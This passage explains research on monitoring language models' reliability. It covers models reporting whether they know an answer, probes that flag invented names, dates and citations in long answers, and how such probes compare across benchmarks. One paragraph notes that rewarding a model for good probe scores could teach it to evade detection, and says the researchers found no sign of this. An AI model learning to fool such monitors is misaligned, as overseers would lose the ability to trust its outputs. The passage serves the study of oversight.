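The trained 7B model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same d′, but a "yes" from the trained model was wrong 27% of the time, compared with 4% for Claude. Most of this difference comes from Claude's higher accuracy, since it was wrong on only 7% of the questions overall. An overseer therefore needs to know both a model's usual error rate on similar questions and how well its reports separate right answers from wrong ones. A "no" can also mislead, because Claude still answered correctly 82% of the time when it said it didn't know an answer.

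The training had some effect beyond the prompts it used. Park and colleagues told the 3B model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know an answer, an instruction it had never trained with. Its choice to answer or abstain matched its actual performance 78% of the time, up from 60%.

To check whether the reports merely reflected familiar wording, they also taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of a set of questions and answers about invented events, then trained it on ordinary trivia to report its knowledge. Its type-2 d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65. This is encouraging because newly learned facts had made models' judgements less informative in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

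However, the control doesn't rule out familiarity. The questions the model had seen were mostly the ones whose answers it had learned, so a model that answered "yes" to every familiar question would do well on this test. As with probes, a stricter test would include questions that the model had seen without their answers.

### Flagging errors in long answers

Most of these experiments use short answers, but people often ask for several paragraphs, which mix correct and invented details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label each detail as supported or not. Each probe scores every token, and a detail's score is the highest among its tokens.

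For Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also trained small additions to the model's weights reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, scored 0.71. The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.88, although the researchers had trained them only to flag invented details.

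At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported details, the better probe caught 72% of the unsupported ones. Suppose an answer contains 60 checkable details, 12 of them invented. The overseer would get 13 or 14 flags, of which about 9 would be right, and about 3 invented details would go unflagged. That would save a fact-checker a lot of work, but they would still need to check the unflagged text when errors could have serious consequences.

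Errors in the labels limit how precise these figures can be. The labels matched a human checker's on 84% of 50 details. When Obeso and colleagues planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling method found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as errors.

They also tried stopping the model and having it abstain whenever the score became too high. On a set of hard factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. The answers that remained after the intervention were more reliable, but reducing errors by a meaningful amount also removed about half of the correct answers. For now, the probe is better suited to flagging answers for a person to check than to withholding them.

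Results like these may not carry over to other tasks. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six sets of questions. Four of the sets put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt, and on one, a score based only on the similarity of the two texts reached an AUROC of 0.98. On a set where models wrote their answers freely, one type of trained probe averaged 0.88 across twelve models. On another set, which tests whether answers stay faithful to supplied documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. An overseer would have to test a probe on the kind of answers it will monitor, and possibly refit it after each model update, because its direction can drift during training.

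In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to flag and help correct claims in long answers. When a probe flagged a claim by Gemma 3 12B, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes scored its retractions and corrections, and the researchers used those scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of that, 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer errors in the first place, 13 from fixing or retracting flagged claims, and 35 from inserting these changes while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

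In use, 85% of the monitor's flags were right, but it caught only 56% of the hallucinations. Rewarding a model for a good probe score could also teach it to avoid detection instead of being accurate. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by computing the rewards from the original model's activations, which the training did not change, and they found no sign of evasion.

These results don't show that the probes detect how a model arrived at an answer. Obeso and colleagues also had each of five models read text written by the other four, and applied the reader's probe. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the probe monitored its own model. A probe on the reader has no access to the writer's activations, so it can detect only that a detail looks doubtful to the reader, not whether the writer recalled, computed or guessed it.
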